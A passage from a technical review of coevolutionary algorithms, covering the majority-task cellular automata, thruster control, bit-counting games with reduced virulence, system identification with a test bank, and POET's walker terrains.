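Juillé and Pollack (1998), in *Coevolutionary Learning*, instead built knowledge of what makes a problem hard into the reward. Their solvers were cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and all update at the same time by the same rule. Their task was the majority task, in which every cell should end up holding whichever value was more common at the start. The standard version has 149 cells, but each cell updates using only its own value and those of its three nearest neighbours on either side. Those seven cells can hold 2⁷ = 128 combinations of values, so a rule is a list of 128 zeros and ones.

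The problems are starting patterns for cellular automata, and they get harder as the share of ones, called the density, approaches one half. Simple coevolution had already worked poorly on these problems. In the experiments in *Coevolving Cellular Automata* (Paredis, 1997), the two populations took turns beating each other, and both did poorly against outside opponents.

Juillé and Pollack shared the rewards in both populations and added a difficulty term, which Cartlidge calls the entropy measure. A pattern earns a reward from a rule only if the rule gets it wrong, and the reward is multiplied by

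E = log 2 + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

where p is the share of patterns of the same density that the rule classifies correctly. E is zero when p is one half and rises to log 2 when p is 0 or 1. There are only two possible answers in this task, so a pass rate of 50% is no better than guessing and a sign that the patterns are too hard. Patterns with a density very close to one half earn almost nothing, and the population of patterns stays among the easier ones until the rules improve.

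Later researchers replaced E with a simpler term. When a rule misclassifies a pattern, the pattern scores the distance between its density and one half. A pattern with 100 ones in 149 cells would score about 0.17, and one with 75 ones about 0.003.

The best rule that Juillé and Pollack evolved was correct about 86% of the time, well ahead of earlier rules. Juillé (1999) later described the general idea as an "ideal" trainer, which keeps pressure on the solvers to adapt.

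It is less clear how much of this success came from coevolution. Werfel, Mitchell and Crutchfield (1999), in *Resource Sharing and Coevolution in Evolving Cellular Automata*, repeated the experiment with Juillé and Pollack's settings and compared it with two simpler methods that drew new patterns equally from all densities. They ran each method 50 times, with 200 rules and 1,000 generations per run. The table shows the share of runs that produced a rule with at least the given accuracy.

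| Method | 70% accuracy | 75% accuracy | 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sharing nor coevolution | 29% | 18% | 6% |
| Sharing only | 43% | 37% | 10% |
| Sharing and coevolution | 47% | 45% | 27% |

Werfel and colleagues conclude that sharing was the key technique. The results in the middle column support this, since sharing doubled the success rate and coevolution then added little. At 80% accuracy, however, most of the gain came from coevolution. Both larger gains are only a little over two standard errors, so the experiment is better evidence that the two techniques help together than that either one matters more. The best rule in any run reached 82.6%, below the original 86%.

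Nor did Werfel and colleagues test coevolution with the difficulty term but without sharing. They ruled out coevolution alone because a somewhat different version had failed earlier. They also did not test removing only the difficulty term. Cartlidge and Bullock report that Juillé and Pollack found they had to restrain the patterns in this way even though they were already sharing rewards.

The term's main drawback is that it depends on knowing what makes a pattern hard. Density is an obvious measure for the majority task, but the walking robot's courses have no single measure of difficulty.

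### Rewarding problems that somebody can solve

A more general rule came from a group at NASA's Ames Research Center. Haith, Colombano and colleagues (1999), in *Coevolution for Problem Simplification*, were interested in tasks where the only feedback is success or failure and a random solver almost never succeeds. Their rule gives each problem a reward of

T / (number of solvers that succeed)

where T, the tractability, is 1 if at least one solver succeeds and 0 if none does. When T is 0 the reward is simply zero. Earlier schemes that rewarded problems for being rarely solved gave an unsolved problem the maximum.

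With 50 solvers, the rule gives the following rewards. The last column shows p(1−p), which under the logistic model measures how much a problem reveals about the solvers.

| Solvers that succeed | Reward | p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0 |

A problem earns no reward if no solver can solve it, the maximum if exactly one can, and less as more solvers succeed. By the measure in the last column, a problem that ten solvers can solve is about eight times as informative as one that a single solver can solve, but it earns a tenth of the reward. The rule therefore favors problems at the limit of the population's ability over those of medium difficulty.

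This can still drive progress because the solvers share rewards too. The only solver to succeed at a problem gets the whole point and is likely to become a parent. If its offspring inherit the ability, ten solvers may soon be able to solve the same problem. The problem's reward then drops to 0.1, while a harder variant earns ten times as much if only one of them can solve it, and nothing if none can.

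Haith and colleagues also tested a version that used a known scale of difficulty. A problem's reward was its difficulty if any solver solved it and zero otherwise, and a solver's fitness was the total difficulty of the problems it solved. This version needs the same kind of prior knowledge as Juillé and Pollack's term, but the version in the table needs only a count of successes.

### The thruster experiment

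The task was to steer a simulated craft floating in two-dimensional space to a target point and stop it there within a short, fixed time. The craft started at some distance from the target and with some velocity. An episode counted as a success only if the craft was at rest at the target, within some margin of error, when the time ran out. Near misses could have earned partial credit, but Haith and colleagues deliberately scored each episode as pass or fail.

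Each solver was a list of 12 weights, which set how the craft's current thrust, velocity and position changed the thrust at the next step. Each problem was two numbers between 0 and 50, the starting distance and speed. The program drew the actual position and direction of motion at random in every generation. Offspring therefore inherited a problem's difficulty but not its exact starting point, which made it harder for solvers to succeed by memorising particular starts.

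There were 50 solvers and 50 problems, and every solver attempted every problem, for 2,500 episodes per generation. Haith and colleagues ran each method ten times for 250 generations. The methods differed only in how they set the difficulty of the problems:

- Uniform sampling drew distances and speeds from the full range throughout.
- Two hand-made schedules raised the upper limit gradually, one quickly and one slowly.
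- Two forms of coevolution used the tractability rule, one with the count of successes and one with the known scale of difficulty.

To compare the methods, they took the fittest solver from each generation and tested it on a standard grid of 625 starting conditions. The score was

100 × (1 − E / E₀)

where E is the solver's total error in final position and velocity over the 625 conditions, and E₀ is the total error if the thrusters never fire. A perfect solver scores 100 and one that does nothing scores 0. Most random solvers do far worse than nothing. Of 1,000 that Haith and colleagues generated, only 11 had a positive score, and the average was −5,000.

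Uniform sampling reached an average final score of 15, and the schedule that rose too steeply reached 25. The slow schedule and the two forms of coevolution all did better, though Haith and colleagues show their scores only as curves on a graph. They describe coevolution as more effective than uniform sampling and more flexible than a schedule, because nobody has to guess how fast the solvers will improve. A schedule with a well-chosen pace also worked, so the main advantage of coevolution here was that it found the pace automatically.

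The averages of 15 and 25 may partly reflect how often a method failed outright. Scores have no lower limit, so one very bad run can greatly reduce the average. For example, nine runs at 90 and one at −660 would average 15. Outright failures matter in practice, but they are a different problem from every run producing a mediocre solver.

The problems changed much as the rule was meant to make them. They began at random difficulties, too hard for almost any solver. Once a solver succeeded at an easy problem, easy problems quickly took over the population, and the average difficulty then climbed again over the rest of the run. Haith and colleagues show this pattern in a representative run of the version with the known scale.

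### Where the tractability rule runs out

The rule has no effect until a solver solves a problem. Until then, every reward is zero and both populations drift, apart from the few top-ranked solvers that the algorithm copies unchanged. Haith and colleagues call this a random search for solvable problems, and in their runs several generations often passed without a success. On a much harder task, the solvers might never succeed at all.

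They had also chosen the difficulty of the task with this in mind. When they allowed a larger margin of error at the target, uniform sampling provided enough selection signal and did as well as coevolution. The benefit they found therefore applies to a limited range of tasks, those too hard for uniform sampling to work well but easy enough for random search to find a first success. They suggest extending that range by starting with some problems that people expect to be simple. Choosing those problems requires the same kind of judgement that Harvey and colleagues used in incremental evolution when they chose a wide paper strip for their robot.

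The thruster task was also unusually well suited to methods that start with easy problems. Solvers that learned to handle small distances and speeds could usually handle large ones too, and schedules with a very low final difficulty produced solvers nearly as good as those from schedules that went much higher. This is probably because the solvers and the craft's motion were both linear, so doubling the starting distance and speed roughly doubled the final error. A solver that became more accurate on easy problems therefore automatically became more accurate on hard ones.

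Haith and colleagues were more concerned about problems that are hard in the wrong way. A problem is useful only if it is hard in the same way as the target task, and there are usually many other ways to be hard. Two numbers defined each problem in the thruster task, and both mattered for the target, which left little room for irrelevant difficulty. Problems that evolve more freely could be rarely solved for reasons unrelated to the ability the experimenter wants. Haith and colleagues saw a need to measure how closely a problem resembles the target, but they had no general way to construct such a measure.

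Luck makes this worse, because a single success is enough to earn a problem the maximum reward. They give the example of a solver that always fires the same thruster and succeeds because one of the starting positions happens to suit it. If each of 50 solvers has an independent 2% chance of solving a problem by accident, and none can really solve it, exactly one will succeed in about 37% of generations. The problem's average reward over all generations is about 0.49, nearly five times what a problem earns if ten solvers can reliably solve it.

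## 2001 to 2005: tests that become too hard to select on

In 2001 Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack published a game that is simple enough to show disengagement as it happens. Cartlidge describes it in detail. Each individual is a string of 100 bits, and its value is the number of ones. When members of the two populations meet, the one with more ones wins. An individual's fitness is the share of a few randomly chosen opponents that it beats. An evolutionary algorithm that counted the ones would solve this task easily, but a coevolutionary algorithm receives only the wins and losses, and it can fail.

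Suppose the worst string in one population has 70 ones and the best in the other has 65. Every member of the first population then beats every member of the second, and the populations are disengaged. In the losing population, a string with 64 ones is no more likely to reproduce than one with 40. Both populations drift until their scores happen to overlap again. They usually get worse in the meantime, because random changes to a string that is mostly ones tend to remove more ones than they add.

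Cartlidge and Bullock adapted the game to make it easier for problems than for solvers. A mutated bit was equally likely to become 0 or 1 in a solver, but had a 75% chance of becoming 1 in a problem. Without selection, solvers therefore drift towards 50 ones and problems towards 75. Once they have drifted there, a randomly chosen solver would equal or beat a randomly chosen problem only about once in 10,000 contests, so disengagement can last a long time.

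The 25 solvers and 25 problems all started as strings of zeros. Each individual met five random opponents and got one point for a win and half a point for a draw. To choose each parent, the algorithm picked five individuals and took the one with the highest score. Each bit of the offspring had a 3% chance of mutating. In the run that Cartlidge and Bullock present as typical, the populations disengaged from generation 150 to 175 and again from 250 to 500.

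### Rewarding problems that sometimes lose

Cartlidge and Bullock (2002), in *Learning lessons from the common cold*, proposed a technique called reduced virulence, which is a stronger remedy than Rosin's phantom parasite. The name comes from natural parasites, which may spread better if they do not kill their hosts too quickly. The fitness of a problem is

2x/λ − x²/λ²

where x is the problem's win rate divided by that of the best current problem, and λ, the virulence, is a number from 0.5 to 1. The formula can also be written as 1 − (1 − x/λ)², so fitness reaches its maximum of 1 when x equals λ. For example, a problem with x = 1 has a fitness of 2/0.75 − 1/0.5625 = 0.89 when λ is 0.75.

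| Virulence | x = 0.5 | x = 0.75 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 |
| λ = 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 |
| λ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

In the top row, fitness always rises with wins, so the problems rank the same as with ordinary scoring. In the middle row, the problem that wins most often ranks below one that wins three-quarters as often, and ties with one that wins half as often. In the bottom row, the problem that wins most often has zero fitness, because the formula reduces to 4x(1−x). This is four times p(1−p) if the best problem beats every solver. Unlike Juillé and Pollack's difficulty term, reduced virulence can be used without knowing what makes a problem hard.

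Cartlidge and Bullock repeated their typical run with the same random numbers but lowered λ from 1 to 0.75 at generation 250. The second period of disengagement did not occur. With λ at 0.75 from the start, the populations stayed engaged throughout and kept a high number of ones.

Those are single runs, but Cartlidge also reports averages over 50 runs of 600 generations each, for a wide range of mutation rates and biases. The populations spent more generations disengaged when the bias towards the problems was stronger, and generally fewer when λ was lower. The phantom parasite always did better than ordinary scoring, but it did worse than a λ of 0.75 or 0.5 when the bias was strong.

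Reduced virulence prevents disengagement but can't end it. If every problem beats every solver, all problems have x = 1 and tie, whatever the value of λ. Cartlidge tested this by starting populations disengaged, with 30 runs for each of three values of λ, and found no difference in how long they took to re-engage. The value of λ matters once a solver has won by chance. With λ at 1, the problem that lost is the least likely to reproduce, and the populations tend to disengage again immediately. With λ at 0.75 or 0.5, the losing problem is likely to have more offspring than the problems that beat every solver.

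### What low virulence costs

Rewarding problems for losing also puts less pressure on the solvers. To measure this effect separately, Cartlidge had a single population play against itself, which keeps it engaged as long as its members differ. After 600 generations, the average over 30 runs was 99.1 ones with λ at 1, 94.8 with λ at 0.75, and 75.1 with λ at 0.5. The best λ is therefore the highest one that still keeps the populations engaged, and that value depends on how uneven the contest is.

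Too much virulence can also be worse than not evolving the problems at all. In another run, Cartlidge replaced the problems in every generation with new ones, spread evenly from 0 to 100 ones. Most had more ones or fewer ones than every solver, so they provided no selection signal. The few in between kept the solvers at about 60 ones, while disengaged solvers drifted at around 50. Solvers that coevolved with problems at a λ of 0.75 had about 90. These figures again come from typical runs.

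There is only one way to be good at the bit-counting game, so it can't show whether reduced virulence also affects what kind of solver evolves. Cartlidge and Bullock designed a matching game to test this, with 50 solvers and 50 problems, each a string of 100 bits as before. A contest uses either the positions where the problem has ones or those where it has zeros, and the solver wins if it matches the problem in at least 30 of them. The more ones a problem has, the more likely the contest is to use those positions. The chance is 50% with 50 ones and 88% with 57.

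When a problem has 50 ones, a solver made entirely of ones wins every contest that uses the ones and loses every contest that uses the zeros. A solver with 50 randomly placed ones can win either kind, but it matches on average only 25 of the 30 positions it needs and wins about 4% of the time. A generalist therefore has to match the problems closely before it can compete with a specialist.

Cartlidge and Bullock compared four set-ups, each illustrated by one typical run:

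- With λ at 1 and no sharing of rewards, the solvers switched back and forth between mostly ones and mostly zeros as the problems changed to escape them. The populations sometimes disengaged.
- With λ at 1 and shared rewards, the solvers split into two groups of specialists, one for each kind of contest. They won about half their contests and stopped improving.
- With λ at 0.5 and no sharing, the solvers became generalists that could win some contests of both kinds.
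- With λ at 0.5 and sharing, they first split into two groups and then became generalists.

Sharing rewards made the solvers more diverse, while lowering virulence kept the problems within reach of some solvers. Diversity alone doesn't prevent disengagement, because every member of a varied population can still lose to every opponent.

The best evidence that reduced virulence helps outside such games comes from sorting networks. Cartlidge evolved networks of 45 exchanges to sort 13 numbers, against problems of 40 lists each. Each method had 30 runs, with populations of 25 to 225, and was measured by the share of all possible inputs that its best network could sort. Both λ = 0.75 and λ = 0.5 significantly outperformed ordinary scoring, the phantom parasite and random lists, especially in small populations. Ordinary coevolution was not significantly better than random lists until populations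 reached 100.

Larger populations made less difference when the solvers and problems were placed on a grid, as in Hillis's experiment. Reduced virulence had a significant advantage there at every population size. Cartlidge attributes this to the descendants of neighbours meeting repeatedly on a grid, which lets problems specialise in the weaknesses of nearby solvers. Cartlidge calls the sorting results suggestive rather than conclusive, because the task is too complex to analyse fully.

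### Adjusting virulence during a run

The best λ may change as one side catches up with the other, so Cartlidge also tried setting it automatically. The method measured engagement by how many of the possible scores occurred in the population. An individual with five opponents can get any of 11 scores, from 0 to 5 in steps of a half. If eight of them occur, engagement is (8 − 1)/(11 − 1) = 0.7. One version set λ to this value, with a minimum of 0.5. It averaged 99.2 ones in the population that played itself, about the same as with λ fixed at 1, and it allowed little disengagement in the game with two populations. On sorting networks it did no better than a fixed λ of 0.5, probably because engagement was below 0.5 most of the time, which kept λ at its minimum.

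Cartlidge and Ait-Boudaoud (2011), in *Autonomous virulence adaptation improves coevolutionary optimization*, replaced this with a rule based on the average score, known as AVA. In each generation, λ changes by

Δₜ = μΔₜ₋₁ + α(1 − μ)(τ − X̄ₜ)

where X̄ₜ is the population's normalised average score, τ is the target for that average, α sets the speed, and μ carries over part of the previous change. The recommended values are 0.56 for τ, 0.0125 for α and 0.3 for μ. If a population's average is above 0.56, its λ falls. With an average that stays at 0.9, the change settles at about −0.004 per generation, so λ takes roughly 120 generations to go from 1 to 0.5. A faster rule applies in the first few generations, when the populations might otherwise disengage at once. On sorting networks and maze navigation, Cartlidge and Ait-Boudaoud found the method more efficient than a fixed λ.

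Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, proposed a method with no settings to tune. It measures disengagement, δ, as the difference between the average scores of the two populations. Whenever δ has grown since the previous generation, the method slows down the population that is ahead and helps the one that is behind. In the leading population, the κ worst individuals replace the κ best, where

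κ = nδ^(1/δ)

rounded up, and n is the population size. In the trailing population the κ best replace the κ worst. The method then subtracts δ from every score in the leading population and adds it to every score in the trailing one, keeping all scores between 0 and 1. Many of the leaders may end up tied at zero, which makes selection among them random.

In a population of 25, κ is 1 when δ is 0.3 and 7 when δ is 0.5. When δ is 0.8, κ is 19, but the two groups overlap, so only six individuals change. At complete disengagement, κ is 25 and no individuals change, so this method too must be applied before disengagement is complete.

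Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge compared substitution with AVA on the bit-counting game, running each of 50 combinations of mutation bias 50 times for 1,000 generations.

| Combinations in which the method | Substitution | AVA |
|---|---|---|
| kept the populations engaged in all 50 runs | 38 | 12 |
| kept them engaged in at least 40 runs | 49 | 42 |
| produced a perfect solver in all 50 runs | 18 | 18 |
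| produced a perfect solver in at least 40 runs | 20 | 21 |

Substitution kept the populations engaged much better than AVA did, but it did not produce perfect solvers more often, partly because with AVA the populations sometimes disengaged only after a solver had reached 100 ones. AVA was also running outside the conditions it was tuned for, which were biases of at least 0.5 and runs of 750 generations. With a very large difference in bias, AVA's solvers came closer to 100 ones than those evolved with substitution.

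Substitution also caused sudden changes. Problems far ahead of the rest appeared and then vanished within a generation or so, when the worst members of their population replaced them. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge warn that these changes might cause disengagement in more realistic tasks, which they had not yet tried.

### Tests as distinctions between solvers

All these methods adjust how often problems beat solvers, which only indirectly indicates how much the results show about the solvers. In 2001 Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack instead selected problems by how well they distinguish between solvers. Miconi and Channon, in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, call this a more radical remedy than punishing problems that win too often.

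A test makes a distinction between two solvers if one passes it and the other fails. If k of n solvers pass, the test makes k(n − k) distinctions, which equals n²p(1 − p), where p = k/n is the fraction that pass. With 50 solvers, a test that one solver passes makes 49 distinctions, and a test that ten pass makes 400.

But two tests may make the same distinctions, and a total score can hide important differences between solvers. Suppose solver A passes tests 1 and 2, solver B passes tests 2 and 3, and solver C passes only test 2. A and B have the same total, but only A passes test 1 and only B passes test 3. The theory avoids this problem by treating every test as a separate objective. One solver is better than another only if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. By this standard, A and B are both better than C, but neither A nor B is better than the other.

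Edwin de Jong and Pollack proved in 2004 that a limited number of tests can compare any given set of solvers as completely as every possible test would. For each ordered pair of solvers, it is enough to keep one test that the first passes and the second fails, if such a test exists. With n solvers that is at most n(n − 1) tests, or 2,450 for a population of 50, and the same test often works for many pairs.

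The result doesn't provide a way to find those tests, and each new generation of solvers may need different ones. Coevolution can search for them. De Jong later developed an archive that keeps an individual only if no other is better in this sense, and that discards some individuals over time to limit its size. Cartlidge and Ait-Boudaoud found that adjusting virulence was more efficient than this archive on their two practical tasks.

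Cartlidge considered rewarding problems directly for spreading out the solvers' scores, but preferred reduced virulence because it usually takes less computing and its parameter λ can be tuned to the task. Another difficulty arises when nobody knows the right answer to a test until they run the test.

### Putting hard tests in a bank

Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *‘Managed Challenge’ Alleviates Disengagement in Co-evolutionary System Identification*, studied system identification, which means working out the hidden structure of a system, such as a machine or a network of genes, from how it responds to tests. The solvers are candidate models, and their fitness depends on how closely they reproduce the system's responses. Each trial on the real system may be slow, expensive or damaging, so it should provide as much information as possible.

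Their algorithm evolves models and tests in turn, and looks for tests on which the current best models disagree most. If two models predict different results, at least one of them must be wrong, and the trial should help to show which. In early experiments, however, the algorithm collected tests so difficult that no model could explain the results, and the models stopped improving. Bongard and Lipson added a test bank to store these results until the models could use them. The full procedure has five steps:

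1. Run a test on the target system and record the response. The first test is random.
2. Evolve the models on all the tests in use, including the new one, starting from the best models so far.
3. If the best model's error is below a threshold ε, keep the new test in use. Otherwise move it to the bank, together with the recorded response.
4. Try adding each banked test to those in use. If the best model's error is then below 2ε, return that test to use permanently and go back to step 2, without a new trial on the target.
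5. If no banked test qualifies, evolve a new test on which the ten best models disagree as much as possible, and go back to step 1.

The second threshold is higher than the first, so a test can return before the models fully explain it, while they can still learn from it. Both thresholds apply to the average error over all the tests in use, so they allow a larger error on any single test as the number of tests grows. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the best model has an average error of 0.05 on nine tests. A tenth test can return from the bank even if the model's error on it is about 1.5, because the average over all ten would still be below the second threshold of 0.2.

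Bongard and Lipson tried the method on a simulated target called the two-eyed monster, a pair of nonlinear differential equations in x and y. A test was a pair of starting values for x and y, and the response was how both changed over the next two seconds. In the parametric version, the form of the equations was known and the algorithm had to find five numbers in them, with ε set to 0.1. In the symbolic version, the five numbers were known and the algorithm had to find the equations, with ε set to 1.

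Bongard and Lipson compared four variants on each version, with 60 runs per variant. The tests were either random or evolved to make the models disagree, and the bank was either on or off. Every run evolved the models 40 times. This took 40 trials on the target without the bank and fewer with it, because some rounds then used a stored result instead. They measured accuracy by the error on 1,000 held-out starting conditions. They plot the average errors and trial counts as curves but don't give the numbers.

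On the symbolic version, evolved tests with the bank produced significantly more accurate models than any other variant and needed the fewest trials. Random tests with the bank needed more trials because most of the tests were easy. The models could soon explain them, so few went into the bank. In one typical run with evolved tests and the bank, the algorithm found the exact equations by the last round.

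On the parametric version, the same combination again had the lowest average error and used the fewest trials. But its standard error overlapped with that of evolved tests without the bank, so the runs are not enough to show that the bank improved accuracy there. Results without the bank varied much more from run to run. The averages also exclude models whose errors grew towards infinity, which could make a variant that produced many such models look more accurate than it was. The reduction in trials on the target is clearer than the gain in accuracy.

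The method needs a suitable ε. If it is too low, nearly every test goes into the bank and the models learn little. Bongard and Lipson had no systematic way to choose ε and had not tested how sensitive the results were to it.

### When the models disagree because all are wrong

Bongard and Lipson found that choosing the tests on which models disagree most can leave the models with nearly equal fitness, even though this choice seems to follow directly from the theory of distinctions. The models disagree before the trial, but their fitness depends on its result. Suppose three models predict final values of 1, 5 and 9. If the target returns 6, the second model is clearly the best. If it returns 200, the errors are 199, 195 and 191, so all three models are about equally wrong, although they disagreed just as much as in the first case.

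The third model still has the smallest error, so selection can favor it. Miconi and Channon's algorithm relies on such differences. Two members of one population face the same opponent, and the one with the better score wins the comparison even if both lost to the opponent. Miconi and Channon report that this eliminates disengagement in tasks with continuous scores. The models of the two-eyed monster also had continuous scores on shared tests, but evolution still stalled. When the answer is 200, a model that predicts 9 is not necessarily closer to the right equations than one that predicts 5. Continuous scores prevent exact ties, but they guide selection only if failing by less reflects greater ability.

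In *Co-evolutionary Variance Can Guide Physical Testing in Evolutionary System Identification*, Zykov, Bongard and Lipson checked whether disagreement among models predicts a test's difficulty. They evolved 300 models of the two-eyed monster on a single test, generated 500 random new tests, and measured how much the ten best models disagreed about each. For each new test, they evolved the models further on that test and the original one, recorded the error on held-out conditions, and restored the models to their earlier state. The more the models had disagreed about a test, the larger the error tended to be after training on it. Disagreement can therefore be used to estimate a test's relative difficulty before it is run on the target.

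Zykov and colleagues used disagreement between models to aim for a chosen level of difficulty. After a round of evolution that makes the models' error worse, their algorithm restores the models and tests from the last successful round and puts the troublesome test in the bank. It then looks in the bank for a test that causes half as much disagreement, or tries to evolve one. A new test's fitness depends on how close its disagreement is to this target, so tests score badly if they are too easy or too hard. After a successful round, the algorithm takes the easiest test from the bank. If the bank is empty, it evolves a new test with no limit on disagreement.

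They tried this on a simulated double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, whose motion is chaotic. The models were linear equations, which could only approximate the pendulum's motion over 0.2 seconds. In ten runs that always used the test with the most disagreement, the error on the tests in use grew very large within eight rounds, while the error on held-out tests did not improve. For the new method, Zykov and colleagues show a single run of 16 rounds, in which they divided the target by 100 after each failure instead of by 2. The error on the tests in use rose midway through the run as tests accumulated, then fell as the models began to capture the pendulum's general behaviour.

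## 2017 to 2020: environments admitted between two thresholds

The coevolutionary methods described so far rank problems by wins, distinctions between solvers or disagreement, and the population moves towards the highest-ranked problems. A minimal criterion replaces the ranking with a pass-or-fail requirement. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) describes it as the minimal task that an organism must complete before it may reproduce. All organisms that complete the task are equally eligible to reproduce, however well they did.

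*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) applied the idea to two populations at once, mazes and the neural networks that navigate them. A maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it, and a network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze. A single run produced a broad range of increasingly complex mazes, along with networks that could solve them, without measuring how novel any maze or network was.

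A maze can reproduce only if some network has solved it, so unbeatable problems, which scored highest under Hillis's scoring, leave no offspring. Haith and colleagues had imposed the same condition in 1999, but their rule also favoured problems that few solvers could solve. Minimal criterion coevolution does not favour any solvable maze over another. It creates no pressure towards harder mazes, and a maze too easy to provide a selection signal still meets the criterion.

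According to Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, the mazes still became more complex, but only through drift. Random mutations make some mazes harder and others easier, and a harder one survives if a network can already solve it. A population that starts with simple mazes has more room to drift towards complexity than away from it. Wang and colleagues also note that the rule can discard useful next steps. If a new maze is slightly harder than one the networks can solve and none of them solves it at the first attempt, the algorithm deletes it, even though one could learn to solve it with a little training.

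The rule is still in use. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) coevolves language models with their tasks, and removes tasks that no model in the population can solve. A second filter removes models that produce gibberish, since random text might occasionally match a correct answer.

### POET step by step

POET, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, admits a new environment if an agent's score in it falls between two limits, rather than requiring that an agent can already solve it. They tested POET on a modified version of the hardcore bipedal walker. Each terrain has settings for the minimum and maximum stump height, gap width and step height, the number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. A stored random seed fixes the exact course.

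The walker loses 100 points for falling and a few points for tilting its body and straining its motors. Wang and colleagues count a terrain as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

POET pairs every terrain with one agent, starting with flat ground and a random network. It then repeats the following steps, although it creates new terrains and attempts transfers only at intervals:

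1. Find the terrains whose own agents score at least 200. Only these may reproduce.
2. Make up to 512 children by mutating the settings of these terrains. A mutation might raise or lower a limit on stump height by 0.2, or a limit on gap width by 0.4.
3. Score a copy of the parent terrain's agent on each child, and reject the child if the score is below 50 or above 300.
4. Rank the remaining children by novelty, which is the average distance between a child's settings and those of the five most similar terrains, past or present.
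5. Take the children in that order and try the whole population's agents on each one. Pair the child with the best agent, check the two limits again, and admit the child if it still passes. Stop when the quota for new terrains is full, and remove the oldest pairs if the population is over its maximum size.
6. Train each agent on its own terrain with one step of OpenAI-ES, using 512 altered copies of the agent.
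7. Attempt transfers by testing every agent on every other terrain, both as it is and after one training step there. If a newcomer beats the terrain's current agent, a copy of the newcomer replaces it.

The limits stay fixed, but the terrains that fall between them change as the agents improve. Once the agents score above 300 on terrains that used to challenge them, POET starts rejecting similar ones. The agents also begin to score above 50 on terrains that were previously too hard. The criterion therefore depends on difficulty relative to the agents' current ability, and the upper limit creates the pressure toward harder terrains that minimal criterion coevolution lacks.

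Wang and colleagues give two accounts of step 4. Their general description ranks the children by novelty, while their description of the walker experiments says that POET admits the lowest-scoring children first. Admitting the lowest scorers first would directly favour harder terrain, whereas ranking by novelty favours any terrain that is different.

### Three candidate terrains

Suppose a terrain with low stumps qualifies as a parent and has three children. The scores and novelty values below are invented, but the limits are the ones POET uses.

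| Child | Score of parent's agent | Novelty | Best score of any agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: much taller stumps | 20 | – | – | Rejected as too hard |
| B: a few narrow gaps | 280 | 1.1 | 315 | Rejected as too easy |
| C: rougher ground | 130 | 0.7 | 190 | Admitted |

Child A fails the first check, which uses only the parent's agent. Another agent in the population might have scored 150 on it, but POET never tries the others on a child that has failed. B and C both pass, and POET considers B first because it is more novel. One of the other agents then scores 315 on B, which is over the upper limit. The best agent scores 190 on C, so C joins the population with a copy of that agent.

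Minimal criterion coevolution would have made the opposite choice, admitting B because an agent has already solved it and rejecting C because none has. POET admits C because training should enable an agent to solve it.

A score of 50 can result from quite different performances. A good walker on flat ground scored 349, so the whole course is worth roughly 350 points. An agent that falls over loses 100 points, so it has to cover about 43% of the course to finish with 50. One that stops and stands still until time runs out needs to cover only about 14%. The upper limit is well above the 230 points that count as a solution, so POET can admit terrains that an agent already completes but could cross faster or with less effort.

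### Compared with direct training and a hand-built path

Wang and colleagues took five terrains that POET had created and solved, and trained new agents on them from scratch with the same version of OpenAI-ES, using five runs per terrain. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground, 13.6 on high stumps, 24.0 on a steep staircase and 19.2 on a mixture of gaps and stumps. All were below the 50 points that POET requires of an agent that has never trained on the terrain, while POET's agents had scored at least 230 on each. The directly trained agents learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stop, which avoided the penalty for falling.

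The comparison favored POET because every target was a terrain it had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm with no fixed goal has to be judged partly after the fact, and that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target set in advance. The five terrains show that POET can solve terrains that direct training does not, but not how often it would solve a terrain the experimenter chose.

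A stronger comparison used a hand-built sequence of terrains that began with flat ground and led towards the same target. Whenever the agent scored 200, each obstacle setting had an equal chance of staying the same or moving one mutation step towards the target. Each attempt could use as many training steps as POET had used on the target and its line of ancestors. This limit excludes most of the training steps POET used on the other terrains in the population, although any of those terrains could have supplied an agent by transfer.

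The targets came from three POET runs of up to 25,200 iterations, each with 20 terrains at a time. One run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. Wang and colleagues graded terrains by how many of three conditions they met: a maximum stump height of at least 2.4, a maximum gap width of at least 6, and roughness of at least 4.5. These values are 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times those of the standard hardcore course. They sampled 18 targets, six from each run, and tried the hand-built path five times on each.

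It often succeeded on terrains that met one condition, but failed on those that met two or three. Its attempts ended farther from the target when the target was harder, and the differences between difficulty levels were statistically significant. After creating a terrain, POET itself needed an average of 638 iterations to solve it if it met one condition, 1,180 if it met two and 2,178 if it met all three.

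This is good evidence that raising every obstacle gradually is not enough on these terrains. But the path moved to harder terrain at a fixed score and never returned to easier terrain, so a different schedule might have done better. It also used only one agent, so the comparison doesn't show how much of POET's advantage came from the order of the terrains and how much from borrowing other agents.

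### What transfer adds

To separate the two, Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times with transfers switched off. New terrains still appeared and agents still trained on them, but no agent could move to another terrain. None of these runs solved a terrain that met all three conditions, but all three ordinary runs did.

The terrains that POET solved without transfer also covered less of the range of possible settings. Wang and colleagues report a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for this difference, but they must have calculated it from the 3,000 sample points they used to measure coverage, because the same test on three runs with transfer and three without could not give a two-sided p-value below 0.1. The absence of the hardest terrains from all three runs without transfer is more persuasive.

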